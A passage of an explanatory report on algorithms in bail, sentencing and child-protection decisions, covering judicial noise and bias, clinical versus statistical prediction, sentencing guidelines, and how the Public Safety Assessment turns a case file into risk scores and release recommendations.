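# Algorithms in Justice and Public Service Decisions: Consistency, Human Judgement and Accountability

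## The decisions at issue and the people who make them

Courts and public agencies in many countries use algorithms to help make decisions about individual people, such as whether someone waits for trial at home or in jail, whether an investigator visits a family, or whether an applicant receives a benefit. These algorithms are computer procedures that take facts about a case and return a score, a recommendation or a finished decision. The main argument for them is consistency, because judges and caseworkers often decide similar cases differently, by margins that researchers have measured, while a computer can apply one rule to every case. Critics reply that the tools add errors of their own, that case files omit things an official would notice, and that nobody may be accountable for the result. The strength of these arguments depends on the decision, so this section first describes how officials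 make two of them.

### A bail hearing and a child protection meeting

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a person in custody after an arrest goes before a court commissioner, a judicial officer who handles first hearings. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) report sitting in on several sessions. The commissioner has a desktop computer showing the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the incident. A prosecutor speaks, mostly about the charges and the criminal record. A public defender may add that the person has a job or family in the county. The arrested person does not ordinarily address the court. Each hearing takes three to seven minutes, and the commissioner sees about 20 to 40 people in an afternoon.

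The commissioner then chooses between a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying anything, and a cash bond, which requires a deposit before release. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies to put up the money. Its procedure for holding someone without bail is so burdensome that Greiner and colleagues found no record of anyone trying it. Commissioners instead use a high cash bond, which can keep a person in jail until the case ends. State law lists factors to consider, including the gravity of the offence, prior convictions and past violations of release conditions. It also limits the amount to what is needed to bring the defendant back to court.

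Utah judges have had less information. In the four counties studied in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), judges made the first bail decision without a hearing. They logged in to an online system, read the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, searched the criminal history if they chose to, and entered a decision. For an earlier report, *A Performance Audit of Utah's Monetary Bail System* (2017), the Utah Office of the Legislative Auditor General asked the state's district and justice court judges whether they had enough information to make fair pretrial decisions. Of those who answered, 60% said no and 27% said yes.

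Social workers make the second decision. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a large Colorado county where teams of about five meet every weekday morning to review new reports from the child abuse hotline. Someone reads each report aloud. Team members look up the family's earlier contact with child protection and the criminal courts, and one of them types notes into a shared document. The team must then agree whether to send an investigator. About a quarter of the discussions last 15 minutes or longer.

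The team sends an investigator in roughly 30% of cases, and many of the other families never learn they were reported. Mistakes in either direction are serious. An investigation can be frightening and, in extreme cases, lead to a child's removal to foster care, while a missed case can end in injury or death. Using California records, Grimon and Mills calculate that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had appeared in an earlier report that nobody investigated.

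### Discretion and the reasons for it

The commissioner and the team both have discretion, meaning legal room to choose between outcomes, but how much they have depends on the kind of case. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the law puts reports about children into two classes. Staff must investigate every report in one class. In the other, which covers neglect, truancy and drug use by parents, they may either investigate the report or close it, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). Utah's bail schedule lists an expected amount for each level of charge, but a judge may set bail well above or below it.

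*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, gives the standard account of why states grant this discretion. Lipsky wrote about police officers, teachers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, who deal with the public directly. He argued that policy as citizens experience it is largely the sum of these workers' decisions, whatever is in the statute. Legislatures leave them discretion because the situations they face are too complicated for rules written in advance, and because the work requires them to respond to each person individually.

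Lipsky also observed that street-level workers rarely have the time to treat each case on its merits, so they develop routines, sorting people into types, rationing their attention and simplifying the task. A commissioner with thirty people to see in two hours is in that position. In Dane County, when the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner ordinarily ordered one. This looks like one of Lipsky's routines, and it shifts much of the commissioner's discretion to the prosecutor.

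### Bias, noise and arbitrary disparity

Discretion allows two officials to read the same file and lawfully reach different outcomes. Explaining what is wrong with that requires distinguishing bias from noise. Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, for everyone or for one group. Noise is unwanted variation in judgements that should be the same.

Take an invented case in which the right bail is $1,000. In one court, five judges who read the file separately set $0, $500, $1,000, $1,500 and $2,000. Their average is exactly right, so the court has no bias, but it has a great deal of noise. In a second court all five judges set $1,500. That court has no noise and a bias of $500. A standard measure of total error combines the two:

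mean squared error = bias² + variance

where the variance is the average squared distance of the judgements from their own mean. The first court scores 0 + 500,000 and the second 250,000 + 0. The consistent court does better on this measure, because squaring penalises large misses heavily. It also overcharges every defendant, where the noisy court overcharges two in five. Consistency is worth having, but it does not settle whether the decisions are any good. There is a practical asymmetry too: noise shows up as soon as several people judge the same case, even if nobody knows the right answer, whereas bias can only be measured against one.

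A disparity in outcome between two cases is arbitrary when no relevant difference between them explains it. Unequal treatment is not wrong in itself. Missed court dates are relevant to bail, so a court would be making a mistake if it treated a defendant who has missed six the same as one who has missed none.

Rules that officials apply evenly but that rest on a poor reason are a harder problem. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, discusses a distinction by the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. A decision can be arbitrary because the decision-maker is inconsistent, or because its basis makes no sense, as when a coach always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. Utah's bail practice is a real example. The Utah Office of the Legislative Auditor General describes a woman with prior convictions,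 arrested for minor retail theft, whose bail was $5,000. A bail bond company would have charged about $500 to post it. She could not afford bail and spent 58 days in custody. Another defendant, facing charges that included aggravated assault, posted more than $275,000 across two cases and was released. The outcomes differed because only one defendant had the money for bail, and software that applied the state's bail schedule without error would not change that.

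Judges can also differ in strictness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, point out that a harsh judge and a lenient one may assess the risk identically but disagree about whether it is worse to release someone who goes on to offend or to jail someone who would not have. Both judges may be rational, but the difference is still arbitrary to the defendant, who did nothing to be assigned the harsher one.

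### Clinical judgement and statistical prediction

Long before modern AI, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a formula could forecast outcomes better than an experienced person. *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compares two ways of using facts about a person to forecast an outcome, such as whether a patient will recover or a parolee will reoffend. In clinical judgement, an experienced person weighs the case in their head, while in statistical (or actuarial) prediction, a fixed formula fitted to past cases produces the forecast.

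Meehl distinguished gathering facts from combining them. An interviewer's impression can enter a formula as a rating, and a clinician can weigh test scores by intuition, so he compared formulas and clinicians only on how they combined facts. He found about twenty studies that allowed a comparison, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. He accepted that an exceptional fact could justify overriding a formula, but thought clinicians would find such facts less often than they supposed.

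William Grove and colleagues repeated the count on a larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. More experienced clinicians were still less accurate than the formulas on average, and clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

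This is strong evidence that formulas combine facts well, but people sometimes cite it for more than it shows. Formulas and people often did about equally well. Most of the studies were in medicine, psychology and education, not in bail courts, where nobody learns what a jailed person would have done if released. The studies also compared people's judgements with those of formulas, so they don't show what happens when a person sees the formula's answer before deciding.

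Formulas do well partly because people use fewer facts than they believe they do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment on bail by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton (2001), in which a rule with only two factors best fit the decisions of 75.5% of participants. Under this kind of rule, one fact settles the matter and the others cannot outweigh it. Wisconsin's statute lists the factors a commissioner is supposed to weigh, but there may be more of them than anyone can weigh in five minutes.

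### Three kinds of algorithm and two roles

The simplest algorithms in public service are fixed eligibility rules. Officials write the policy, and programmers turn it into software that checks, for instance, income against a limit. None of the rules come from statistics. Programmers can still make mistakes, or fill gaps in a vague policy with choices that were not theirs to make. The software also cannot take account of facts that its designers did not foresee. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an assessment for a state-funded caregiver in which the assessor, answering a question about foot problems, recorded that an amputee had none.

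A risk score is a number that ranks people by the estimated chance of an outcome such as rearrest. It is calculated with a formula fitted to past cases, and the tool usually recommends a different treatment for scores above a threshold. The Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges, uses age and criminal history. The Colorado child protection tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the chance of removal to foster care within two years. Most such tools use old-fashioned statistics, though people often call them AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one real-world use of advanced machine learning in crime risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

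Language models, the newest kind of algorithm, are AI systems trained on text. They can read a case file and write a reasoned answer, taking in the officer's paragraph or the hotline report, which a conventional score leaves out. But they have no short list of factors and weights for a defence lawyer to check.

Any of the three can either support a decision or automate it. In decision support, the output informs a person who makes the decision, as when a Dane County commissioner receives a printout and is free to ignore it. An automated decision takes effect without anyone judging the individual case, as when benefits software rejects an application. Some arrangements fall in between, such as a protocol adopted in Pittsburgh that made investigation mandatory for families above a high-risk threshold but left the other cases to staff.

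### What the person and the algorithm have to go on

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a compact notation to compare machine and human forecasts. The outcome, such as whether a released defendant is rearrested, is Y. Recorded facts such as age, charge and prior convictions are X. Facts that the human sees but the data lack are U, for "unobservables"; the authors' examples are an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo. Irrelevant or barely informative cues, such as demeanour or the judge's own fatigue, are ε. The machine's forecast is f(X) and the human's is g(X, U, ε), where f and g are the ways each turns information into a prediction.

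Because f takes only X, two people with the same record always get the same score, and ε cannot affect it. But this treats cases as alike whenever they match in X, so two people with the same record get the same score even if they differ in some important U. A human can take U into account but is also exposed to ε, and a judge cannot easily tell the two apart. For example, remorse counts as U in this scheme and demeanour as ε, but a judge reads both from the person's face.

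The amount of U depends on the setting. In Utah it was small, because the judge never met the defendant and saw only the officer's short statement besides the charges and criminal history. In Dane County it also included whatever the lawyers said aloud. In the Colorado meetings it was very large, because the tool's data did not contain the current allegation, which the team had met to discuss.

This affects how to interpret apparent failures of human judgement. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an Allegheny County web page, reports that before the county introduced its risk score in August 2016, staff closed 27% of the highest-risk cases without investigation and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Some of that was surely noise. But if a ranking is based on past records, a family with a clean history and an alarming new allegation will rank near the bottom, and staff would be right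 to investigate.

The framework raises three separate questions: how close the tool's prediction f(X) comes to Y, whether its forecasts are more accurate than the human's, and whether judges or caseworkers make better decisions when they receive it as advice. A score can predict fairly well and still do no better than judges. It can also beat judges in a simulation but change nothing in court, because they disregard it or depart from it in the wrong cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone in Dane County's choice between signature bond and cash bail.

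Even a perfect forecast would not be enough to decide a case. A sentencing judge also weighs deterrence and just punishment, which are not part of the predicted outcome. Imai and colleagues observe that a bail score estimates the chance of rearrest if the defendant is released without cash bail. The judge also needs to know whether requiring cash bail would change that chance.

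## How much the outcome depends on who decides

The usual measure of noise is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance in the previous section's formula for total error. The formula can therefore also be written:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The equation holds because each judge's error is the court's average error plus that judge's distance from the court's average. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term, which averages to zero because distances from a mean cancel. Bias and noise therefore count equally towards total error. Slides from the National Academies compare estimates that all miss by 3.16 in one direction with estimates that centre on the truth but have noise of 3.16, and both have a total error of 10. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who wrote *Noise* (2021) with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, told Nesterak in *A Conversation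 with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that he had studied bias all his life before he noticed how little people knew about noise, the other half of the equation.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Some judges are harsher than others across the board, and the spread in their average severity is level noise. Judges also react differently to particular kinds of case, which produces pattern noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), a paper that applies the book's ideas to cancer treatment, gives the relation between them:

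system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

System noise is the total. In this invented example, three judges each sentence the same three offenders, and the figures are months in prison.

| | Theft | Fraud | Robbery | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 9 | 27 | 27 | 21 |
| Judge B | 6 | 24 | 42 | 24 |
| Judge C | 21 | 21 | 39 | 27 |
| Case average | 12 | 24 | 36 | 24 |

The judges' averages are 3 months below the court's average, equal to it, and 3 months above it. Level noise² is therefore (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6.

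If A were equally lenient in every case, A would give each offender 3 months less than the case average, or 9, 21 and 33 months. A's real sentences differ from those figures by 0, +6 and −6. The same calculation gives −6, 0 and +6 for B, and +6, −6 and 0 for C. Pattern noise², the average of the nine squared differences, is 24. It makes up most of system noise², which is 30, so sentences for the same offender have a standard deviation of about 5.5 months. Judge C, for example, is the harshest on average but gives the lightest sentence for fraud.

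Pattern noise has a stable part and a passing part. If C always goes easy on fraud, a lawyer who knows C can predict it. But C may also have been tired or short of time that day, which is called occasion noise. Researchers can separate the two only by giving judges the same file again. If repeat sentencing showed that 4 of the 24 came from day-to-day variation, the other 20 would be stable pattern noise.

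### The same file in front of many judges

The direct way to measure noise is a noise audit, in which many judges are given the same file and their answers are compared. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, describe an early one from 1974, in which 50 federal judges in and around New York received identical reports on a series of offenders. In one case the most severe judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose 3 years. The judges differed across the whole group, not just because of a few eccentric members. Judges with more years on the bench were no closer to their colleagues than those with fewer.

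*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports the first national survey. In the autumn of 1979, interviewers visited 264 federal judges in their chambers and asked them to sentence 16 hypothetical offenders, half bank robbers and half fraudsters. Each description gave seven facts, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime, and the amount of money involved. Judges could combine prison, supervision and a fine as they liked, and stated how long the offender should actually serve. For the 208 judges in the analysis, Clancy and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in sentences came from the case, from the judge's general severity, and from interactions, which are mostly judges reacting differently to the same fact.

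| Decision | Case | Judge | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

If the judges had agreed perfectly, the first column would be 100% throughout. For prison terms, the facts of the case explained less than half of the variation. The 21% due to the judge is level noise. Of the 34% in the last column, 22.8 points came from judges giving different weight to particular facts, above all whether the crime was robbery or fraud. This pattern noise was about as large as the level noise. The average prison term was seven years. The Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of Kahneman's book, describes a study with the same average in which two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

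These judges read only a few lines about fictional people. They might have disagreed less if they had seen real files, though Clancy and colleagues cite earlier research in which sentencing and parole officials used no more than about five factors. Judges may also pay little attention when their answers have no consequences, and carelessness looks the same as disagreement in the results.

*Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2026) avoids both problems by using an exam that people in Poland sit at the start of a judicial career. Each of 232 candidates had 390 minutes to read the same court file of more than 100 pages, write a sentencing judgement and justify it at length, and their careers depended on the result. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, 54% of them gave the offender a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service,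 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. For the same theft, some would have dropped the proceedings or imposed a fine equal to the price of six Big Macs, while others would have imposed four months in prison or 300 hours of community service.

Of the three, this is the best evidence that sentencing noise is not caused by case files with little detail or by careless answers. The candidates spent over six hours on the kind of decision a Dane County commissioner makes in minutes, and they still disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. But they were not yet experienced judges, and some may have written what they thought examiners wanted. The examination also cannot distinguish candidates who were generally harsh from those who reacted strongly to this offender, because that would require several files per candidate.

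### Real cases and the luck of the draw

The other method uses real decisions. Many courts assign cases to judges at random, so over hundreds of cases each judge in a courthouse should receive much the same mix. If one judge's sentences are longer on average, the judge is the likely reason. The stakes are real and the samples can be very large, but no two judges decide the same case, so the method captures only differences in their averages. In the invented court above, it would detect the differences between the judges' averages of 21, 24 and 27 months but miss the other four-fifths of noise².

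Courts where several judges vote on the same case offer a partial check on whether pattern noise occurs in practice. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) describes research by Henrik Sigstad on more than 2,900 such cases in Norway, Brazil and the United States. When judges disagreed, the one who was more lenient overall took the harsher side in up to half of the cases. Pattern noise is therefore common in real courts too, and a judge who is lenient overall may not be the more lenient one in a particular defendant's case.

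The widest recorded gaps between judges are in American asylum cases. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research organisation, uses government data to publish each immigration judge's record over six years. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that in the San Francisco court, one judge granted asylum in 4.8% of cases and another in 97.1%. In New York City the extremes were 2.6% and 92.4%. Boston, Sacramento and Arlington each had a range of about 85 percentage points.

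Some of this variation has nothing to do with the judges' attitudes. TRAC warns that judges' caseloads differ in the applicants' nationality and in how many have a lawyer or are in detention, all of which affect the chance of success. Timing also matters, because the national grant rate fell from over 50% early in the Biden presidency to 19.2% in August 2025. A judge who decided most cases early in that period would look some 30 points more generous than an equally strict colleague who decided most of them late. Chance adds a little more variation, since the standard error of the grant rate for a judge with 100 decisions is up to 5 points.

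Differences in caseload alone are unlikely to explain the 92-point gap between the two San Francisco judges. If both had applied the same standard, at least 97% of one judge's applicants and fewer than 5% of the other's would have had winning cases. Caseloads in the same building could differ that much only if the court had sorted cases almost perfectly by strength. The judges' own standards probably explain a large part of the gap. However, these are the two most extreme judges in the court, and the difference between two typical colleagues is much smaller.

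TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) counts 279 immigration judges who were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, about 38% of those in post at the end of fiscal 2024. The San Francisco court has closed (Rodriguez, *San Francisco immigration court shuts down after purge of judges*, Associated Press, 2026). Among 130 judges who decided cases throughout the six years to June 2026, three-quarters now deny asylum more often than they did in 2021. In June 2026 judges denied 94% of cases nationally. At that rate judges have little room to differ, so noise in current decisions has very likely fallen, whether or not the decisions are right.

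### Judges before and after lunch

Courts rarely put the same file before the same judge twice, so evidence on occasion noise is mostly indirect. The best-known example is a 2011 study by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards, which sat in three sessions a day separated by meal breaks. The boards ruled in prisoners' favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then choose the easier option of refusing.

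The conclusion depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed lawyers, a panel judge and prison and court staff, and learned that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to win, usually came last in a session. Danziger and colleagues answered in *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard* (2011) that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. But Chatziathanasiou (2022) points out in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that they did not report how much of it remained.

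Much of the fall in favourable rulings before a break could occur even with a judge who never tires. In the Israeli data, a favourable ruling took 7.4 minutes on average and an unfavourable one 5.2. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who makes no errors but avoids starting a case that looks too long to finish before the break. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases could be finished in time, against 46% of the unfavourable ones. The last rulings before a break are therefore mostly refusals, and the judge hears the longer cases at the start of the next session. The simulated share of favourable rulings fell about as steeply as the real one.

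A much larger study, *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022), found a small effect in 96,318 first hearings before 41 judges in a large American city. After adjustment for differences between the cases, release rates fell by about 6 percentage points in the hours before lunch and again before dinner. Rates did not recover after the meal, as they should if food and rest were the cause, and they stayed flat for the rest of each shift. There is also evidence that hunger can make judges more lenient. *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction* (Wu, 2026) reran the data and code of an earlier study of courts in Pakistan and India and confirmed that Muslim judges acquitted more often on days with longer Ramadan fasts, by about 10% for each extra hour.

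Chatziathanasiou objects in particular to the use of "hungry judges" as an argument for AI in the courts, since almost any machine seems better than a judge who jails people because of hunger. The objection is fair. The same judge's decisions do vary from one occasion to another (occasion noise), but the stable differences between judges are better documented and probably larger. In Harris County, Texas, for example, a magistrate's decisions are more consistent with each other than with those of other magistrates.

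### Sentencing guidelines, the earlier remedy

The United States tried to reduce disparities in sentencing with a formula long before risk scores became common. In the early 1970s Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, called the power of sentencing judges "terrifying and intolerable", and the 1974 experiment, which he helped to organise, seemed to prove him right. Liberals who wanted equal treatment and conservatives who thought judges too soft both supported reform, and Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984. The act created a commission to write binding guidelines, which took effect in November 1987.

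Anderson and colleagues describe the resulting grid of 258 boxes. One axis scores the offence and the other the offender's criminal history, and the box where they meet gives a range of sentences. The top of the range is at most about 25% above the bottom, so if the minimum is 40 months, the maximum is at most about 50. Judges could go outside the range only in limited circumstances, for instance when the defendant had helped to prosecute others and the prosecutor agreed to a lower sentence. The grid was a fixed rule, like those in benefits software, but judges and probation officers calculated the range by hand.

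Disparity fell under the guidelines, though by less than their narrow ranges might suggest. Using the random assignment of cases to judges, Anderson and colleagues estimated that the average sentences of two typical judges in the same courthouse differed by 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87 and 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. They could not fully isolate the guidelines' effect, because Congress was introducing mandatory minimum sentences in the same years. They also compared the sentences judges announced rather than the time people served, which a parole board could even out before the guidelines.

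In 2005 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the binding federal sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. Two decisions in 2007, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009 to their judges. A defendant who drew a judge one standard deviation harsher than average received a sentence 2.6 months longer before *Booker* and 5.3 months longer after the 2007 decisions.

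Later reports had similar findings. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared judges within 30 cities and found that the differences in their sentencing had kept growing, though more slowly after 2011. VICE News reported that the differences had grown in 25 of the 30 cities. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, with data to December 2020, found that in half of the country's federal courthouses the judges' median sentences differed by 16 months or more.

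The guidelines bound judges but not prosecutors, who choose the charge and so decide which cell of the sentencing grid a case falls into. Yang found that charging was a prominent source of disparity after *Booker*. Whether prosecutors brought charges with mandatory minimums seemed to depend on which judge had the case. A rule that constrains one official can shift discretion to another whose choices are harder to see, and a study that compares only judges will miss that shift.

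### Disagreement about values

Noise is unwanted variation, and someone has to decide which variation is unwanted. Judges disagree about what punishment is for, and if the law allows several answers, two judges may give the same offender different sentences without either making a mistake.

Clancy and colleagues found that sentences depended a good deal on the judge. They asked the judges about their aims in four of the 16 cases. In most of these, no single aim had a majority, and judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets usually gave longer prison terms than those who hoped for rehabilitation. Judges' attitudes and region together accounted for about 40% of the differences in their average prison terms, and judges who called themselves liberal gave less prison time. The 40% figure may be too high, because the statistical method picked the best predictors from a long list using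 only 116 judges. The judges also named their aims after choosing the sentence, so they may have been rationalising.

However, the 1974 experiment by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, found that judges' disagreements about specific issues, such as heroin addiction or a guilty plea, had no noticeable effect on the extent of the disparity. The report concluded that settling these disagreements would do little to reduce it. Differences over the broad purposes of punishment could still have mattered, but it would be a mistake to assume that every unexplained gap between two judges reflects a considered difference in principle.

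Even when judges differ on principle, the difference is arbitrary to the defendant, whose sentence depends on which judge they happen to get. Assigning judges by chance does not produce a compromise between the competing values either, since each defendant is sentenced according to one judge's view. Averaging the sentences of three judges who decide independently would come closer to a compromise. It would cut noise² to a third, from 30 to 10 in the invented court, but would not change any bias the judges share.

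A binding rule stops the outcome from depending on who decides, but it applies one set of values to everyone, and those values may be bad. Under the federal guidelines, crack cocaine brought much heavier sentences than the same weight of powder. Anderson and colleagues do not count this as disparity between judges, because every judge had to apply the same rule. In *Kimbrough* the Supreme Court allowed judges to depart from the guidelines when they disagreed with that policy. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal trial judges thought advisory guidelines served the purposes of sentencing best, and 3% preferred the old binding ones. The freedom to depart from the guidelines also made a defendant's sentence depend more on which judge heard the case.

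## How a risk score turns a file into a recommendation

The federal sentencing guidelines converted a case into numbers under rules that a commission wrote. A risk score also adds up points, but researchers derive the points from records of what earlier defendants did after release. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the most widely used pretrial tool in the United States, is a good example because its developers publish the whole formula. To build such a tool, developers choose an outcome to predict, gather past cases, fit weights, round them to points, set thresholds and attach advice to each band of scores. Several of these steps involve value choices that are easy to mistake for technical ones.

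### Choosing an outcome and gathering cases

A judge setting bail wants to know whether the defendant will return to court and whether he will commit a crime. Court records show missed hearings fairly well, but nobody has a record of every crime, so the developers of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) used arrests. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, an initiative that helps courts use the tool, defines a "new criminal arrest" to include a citation or summons as well as being taken into custody. The third outcome the PSA predicts is an arrest for a violent offence.

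Using arrest as a stand-in for crime is a value choice. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and some people who are arrested have done nothing wrong. Two people who behave identically can also have different arrest records if police patrol one person's neighbourhood more heavily. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) defends the tools but accepts that official records carry some bias. It recommends also checking scores against convictions, filed charges or people's own reports of what they did.

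Child protection tools have the same difficulty. The Colorado tool predicts removal to foster care because agencies record removals, whereas much maltreatment stays hidden. But removal is the agency's own decision. A warning therefore counts as correct even if the agency removed the child without good reason, and a family counts as safe if nobody noticed a child suffering at home.

For the PSA, researchers collected 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions and analysed 750,000 of them to find the nine factors that predicted best, according to Utah Courts' *PSA FAQs*. Most earlier tools used data from a single county. Even those that used data from several counties gave a single score for missed hearings and new arrests, as Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* explains. The PSA reports the two risks separately, which is useful because they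 call for different responses. A text reminder may help someone who forgets court dates, but it will not prevent a new crime.

Even a large dataset can contain outcomes only for people who were released from jail. Bechtel, Cohen and colleagues note in their review of pretrial research, *Evidence Over Imitation*, that released defendants probably have lower risks than those judges kept in jail. The weights are therefore based on the kind of people judges were already willing to release.

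### From weights to points

The PSA's developers fitted the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The model is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of the outcome, each x is a fact about the person (for example, 1 if another charge is pending and 0 if not), and each b is a weight. The software finds the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. A factor with weight b multiplies the odds by e^b, called its odds ratio. A factor with an odds ratio of 2 would raise odds of 0.25 to 0.5, or a chance of 33%.

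Christopher Lowenkamp, one of the PSA's developers, said they rounded the odds ratios to make scoring easier and to help the tool work in new places (Stanford Law School, 2019). The PSA only approximates the fitted model, which would multiply odds ratios instead of adding points.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for every factor. In a hypothetical case, police have arrested a 22-year-old man for theft. He has another misdemeanour theft case open, has one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and missed one hearing eight months ago. He has no felony or violent convictions and has never received a jail or prison sentence. A dash means the score does not use the factor.

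| Factor | Answer | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | 0 |
| Current charge is violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearings, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
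| Missed hearings, earlier | None | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Points (maximum)** | | **4 (7)** | **7 (13)** | **2 (7)** |
| **Result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

The last row comes from fixed conversion tables. On the failure-to-appear scale, 3 or 4 points give a score of 4, and on the new-arrest scale, 7 or 8 points give a score of 5. The violence flag appears at 4 points. If the man's charge had been robbery, he would have had 4 points on the violence scale and a flag, but his other two scores would not have changed, because neither uses the current charge.

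### Thresholds and the local matrix

A regression can estimate that someone has a 20% chance of a new arrest, but it cannot show whether 20% is high. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, and a little algebra shows why. Let J be the harm of jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and R the harm of releasing someone who goes on to have a new arrest. If the chance of arrest is p, the expected harm of release is pR and the expected harm of jail is (1 − p)J. Jail is the less harmful option when

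p > J / (J + R)

A court that jails people above 20% is therefore treating a wrongful release as four times as bad as a needless detention. At a threshold of 50%, it would be treating them as equally bad. Past cases can supply an estimate of p, but somebody has to judge what J and R should be. The calculation also assumes that jail prevents the arrest and does no other harm, but a risk score does not show what an intervention would change.

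The PSA's conversion tables are the same everywhere, but a team in each jurisdiction decides what should follow from each score. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes a grid with the failure-to-appear score on one axis and the new-arrest score on the other. Each box gives a presumptive level of release. At the lowest level a person gets reminders of court dates and little else, while higher levels may bring monthly check-ins or electronic monitoring. Judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and jail staff normally have input into the grid.

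A new team has to fill in the boxes of the grid before it knows what the scores mean locally. In the places where researchers developed the PSA, about 90% of people with a score of 1 succeeded on release, but another county learns its own rate only after using the tool for some time. The guide advises teams to analyse their results and adjust the grid.

Many teams also add exceptions for serious charges. Someone with no criminal record who faces a first-degree violent charge scores very low, so under the matrix alone the recommendation would be release with few or no conditions. For such charges, a team may tell judges to consider a stricter level whatever the scores. This may be sensible, but it is a decision about how much risk to accept when the alleged crime is grave, and the PSA's estimates neither support nor contradict it. The guide warns that too many exceptions would bring back the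 inconsistent decisions that the matrix is meant to reduce.

The imaginary man's scores of 4 and 5 could therefore lead to quite different advice in two counties. The guide's sample grids never recommend cash bail, which the guide says has no good evidence behind it. But cash bail was one of the two recommendations that Dane County's framework could produce.

### AUC, or how well a score ranks people

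Counting correct predictions is a poor way to judge a tool when the outcome is uncommon. Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen (2020), in *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL*, examined 6,345 cases in which the defendant spent at least a day on release. In 15.5% of them, the defendant was arrested again before the case ended. Predicting no new arrest in every case would have been right 84.5% of the time, but it would have been of no use to a judge because the prediction would be the same for every defendant.

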